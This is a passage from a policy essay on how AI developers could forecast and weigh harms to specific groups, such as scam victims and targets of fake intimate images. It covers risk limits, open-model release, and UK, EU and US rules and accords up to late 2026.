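Both approaches make it easy to count the same disadvantage twice. Suppose the loss to members of B would have a severity of 2 for someone on an average income, and the lab doubled it to 4 because members of B are poor and would struggle to recover. If the lab then also applies the income weight of 2.5, it counts their poverty twice and gets a total of 1,970 for B. Counting poverty only in the severity gives 800, and counting it only in the weight gives about 985. A is narrowly ahead if the lab counts poverty once, in either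 place, but counting it twice makes B look almost twice as important as A.

To avoid this, the lab could drop the income weight and count everything the harm does to a person as severity, including how hard it is to recover. It could still add a prioritarian weight without double counting, provided that weight depends on how badly off people were before the harm. The probability already includes exposure, so a lab that gives B extra weight merely because its members are more likely to suffer needs a separate reason, such as the belief that it is unfair for a few people to carry most of the risk of a product that others enjoy.

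A limit on the risk per head expresses that belief more directly. The lab would decide that no group's expected harm per member may exceed, say, 0.01. Group A, at 0.001, is well under the limit, while B, at 0.08, is over it until a safeguard cuts its risk to an eighth of that. In industrial safety, Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used a similar limit, treating a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 as roughly the most that a hazard should impose on any member of the public.

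But a limit does not account for the size of the group. Ten people with an expected harm of 0.011 each would hold up a release, while a hundred million people at 0.009 each would not, although their total expected harm is 900,000. A lab can also get round the limit by defining the group more broadly. If it merges B with 90,000 people from A, the expected harm is 890 among 100,000 people, or 0.0089 each, which is under the limit. Someone outside the product team should therefore define the groups before anyone estimates the probabilities.

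A lab could rate the severity of harms using the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles define severity by scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people suffer it) and irremediability (how hard it is to restore the victims to where they were). Under the principles, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irremediable.

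The UK Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* illustrates why irremediability should be considered separately. It describes a web page with links to AI models that offenders had adapted to imitate 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. The scope, meaning the number of people harmed, is tiny compared with most fraud, but the victims cannot recover every copy of those models, and each copy can produce new images indefinitely. A lab using the formula should leave scope out of severity because the formula already has a separate term for the number of people.

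People who know a group should help set severity as well as probability. Cerise and colleagues point out that some laws on sexual deepfakes define an intimate image through a "white, western lens", which leaves out women whose communities regard other pictures as intimate. A developer in California might rate the severity of a picture of a woman without her headscarf as nearly zero, while some of the women affected would rate it higher.

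No single rule handles all of these cases, so a lab could rank groups by their unweighted totals, use a per-person limit to identify small groups in great danger, and publish the break-even weights. Readers could then see whether their ethical disagreements change the ranking.

### Stereotypes, lost benefits and tips for abusers

A list of vulnerable groups can turn into a list of stereotypes. Surveys don't support the popular belief that older people fall for scams more often, so a lab that shared it would overestimate their probability of being scammed. Estimating probability and severity separately makes this error easier to spot, because the lab has to say whether older people get scammed more often or lose more each time. This doesn't help with groups that nobody has surveyed, and the lab's estimates for them may still be based on stereotypes.

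Paternalism is harder to avoid. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) compares public discussion of the technology's effects on Black communities with academic research, and finds that both mainly portray Black people as lacking authority over the remedies. The six steps could easily repeat this if survivors supply the probabilities and managers choose the safeguards. Affected people would need a say in the fourth step as well as the third. Since no group has a single opinion, the lab should also prefer safeguards that individuals can switch on or off, such as a block on pictures of their own face.

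Restrictions can also take away something people value, as a strict check on voice cloning would for patients losing their speech. The lab can include this loss in the formula by estimating benefits as well as harms. Suppose blocking all automated calls to members of B would prevent all 800 units of harm, but would also stop a reminder service worth 0.1 units to each member, or 1,000 units in all. Giving B a higher weight would not justify the block, because the weight multiplies the benefit as well as the harm. At a weight of 3, the block would prevent 2,400 units of harm but remove 3,000 units of benefit.

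But that calculation treats B as one person. Without the block, about 200 people would suffer a harm of 4 each, while the block would take a small convenience from 10,000. Someone who thinks that many small conveniences can't make up for one person's ruin would still want the block. Choosing between these views is a moral decision, which the people in B are better placed to make than the lab. Most of them would probably prefer to decide individually.

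A forecast might also give abusers ideas. For most of the harms in this history that danger seems small, because the men who traded fake nudes on Telegram already knew that one photograph was enough. The danger is greater with a warning that a new search tool can find women who have moved to escape a partner, since some of those partners may not have thought of trying it. Researchers who find a security flaw in software often tell the company privately and wait, commonly for 90 days, before they publish. A lab could likewise tell refuges and police first, give them time to prepare, and then publish which groups are at risk and the probabilities, without explaining how the abuse would be done.

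### Competitors, open models and catastrophes

If a company writes down that its product will probably hurt 200 people, those people's lawyers can use the forecast against it. A rival without a forecast can release sooner and say later that nobody could have known. Managers therefore have good reasons to avoid forecasts or to push the numbers down. If they halve B's probability, its expected harm falls to 400, and nobody outside the company can tell. Scoring would expose a lab that did this repeatedly, but only after several releases, and it would matter only if someone with power over the company cared about the score.

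Large customers and insurers might care whether a lab has run such a forecast. A school system could ask for one before buying a chatbot, and an insurer could charge more if there isn't one. Neither would help the victims of an app that a few anonymous people run from abroad. A large lab's forecast can restrain that lab and those who build on its models, but not the makers of undressing apps, who already know whom their product will harm.

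Nobody can recall an openly published model. A company that withdraws a tool from its own servers after 30 days prevents about 92 percent of the first year's harm, assuming the harm would have arrived evenly. Withdrawing a published model prevents almost none, so the 30-day score is useful mainly for the next release. A forecast for an open model should cover several years and assume that users will remove the safeguards, and the lab should set a lower threshold for delaying release.

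The lab might object that a competitor will publish a similar model in three months anyway, so its own release adds only three months of harm. If this is true, the forecast should account for it, since the probability is supposed to measure what the release adds. But every lab can make the same excuse about the others, and then each forecasts very little harm even though the victims face the combined harm. Reporting two figures, one for the release and one for the capability in general, would at least show the public how much the excuse lowers the forecast.

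Finally, the formula itself doesn't favour ordinary harm, although some people worry that forecasting scams and fake nudes would distract labs from catastrophes. Suppose a severity of 1 means losing a week's wages and a death counts as 10,000. A one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people comes to 10 million units, more than 5,000 times the total for groups A and B. A limit per head would miss this catastrophe almost completely, because the catastrophe adds only about a one in eight million risk of death for each person on Earth. This is a strong reason not to rely on such a limit alone.

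The two kinds of forecast compete for money and staff, but forecasting ordinary harms is useful even to people who care most about catastrophes, because ordinary harms happen often enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. A team that has scored 20 forecasts about fraud and image abuse will know how overconfident it tends to be. It is uncertain how much of that skill would carry over to events that have never happened, but no team can practise on catastrophes.

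### What the law and voluntary commitments require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to name groups in advance. Article 27 requires certain organisations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk AI system. They must identify the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, and how the organisation will respond if that harm occurs.

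This covers much of the second and fourth steps, but it applies to the organisations that use a system, not to the lab that developed it. These are mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The article would not normally cover companion chatbots or image generators, and it does not require probabilities. No one has to comply yet, because the amendment that banned nudification apps also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

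The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI does address labs, but signing it is voluntary. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A lab could include sexual abuse with its image tool among these other risks, but it could also avoid forecasting the abuse by arguing that it was not systemic. xAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter, and five months later X users were asking its chatbot to alter images of strangers to show them in bikinis.

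British law had discouraged some of the most useful tests. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, explained that companies broke the law or ran a serious legal risk if they checked whether a model would produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images of real people. As a result, he wrote, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed.

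Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has let ministers make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. A government announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, said ministers would be able to authorise developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Involving a charity that sees child abuse images every day is close to the role of frontline bodies in the procedure.

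The power permits testing but does not require it. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Baroness Kidron and three other members of the House of Lords proposed a similar duty. Their amendment, in the papers for UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, would have required online services to assess how likely people were to use them to create child abuse images. If a service covered by Britain's Online Safety Act found a risk, it would have had to report it to the regulator Ofcom within two working days and agree on steps to reduce it.

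In March 2026 the Lords voted for broader amendments that would have made companies assess a chatbot's risks before offering it to the British public, with up to five years in prison for breaches, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The government preferred to regulate chatbots through the Online Safety Act and asked the Lords in April to accept its own version, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records.

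*Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, by the law firm Wiggin, reports that the final Act made it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content, and gave ministers a power to regulate the risks of illegal AI content. Another law firm, RPC, still treated the offence as a proposal in June, after the bill had become law. The offence Wiggin describes conflicts with the government's earlier preference for regulation over criminal penalties. Neither account shows that British developers must now forecast which groups a chatbot will harm.

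Another part of the Act may encourage forecasts indirectly. Since June it has been an offence to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using it on someone who had not consented. A dated forecast with a safeguard attached would help prove this, but a forecast that managers had ignored would badly damage the defence. The offence covers only tools that a reasonable person would consider made or supplied for this use, so the developer of a general image generator may feel safe without a forecast or a safeguard.

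The United States relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: measures to monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

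In December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

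An auditor could do several jobs that a lab should not do for itself, such as checking that the lab defined the groups before it estimated the probabilities, or that nobody dropped the helpline's answer. But the risks Mascellino lists from the accord are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems on their own. An auditor who kept to that list would have no reason to ask a company about scam victims, or about women whose pictures its users had altered.
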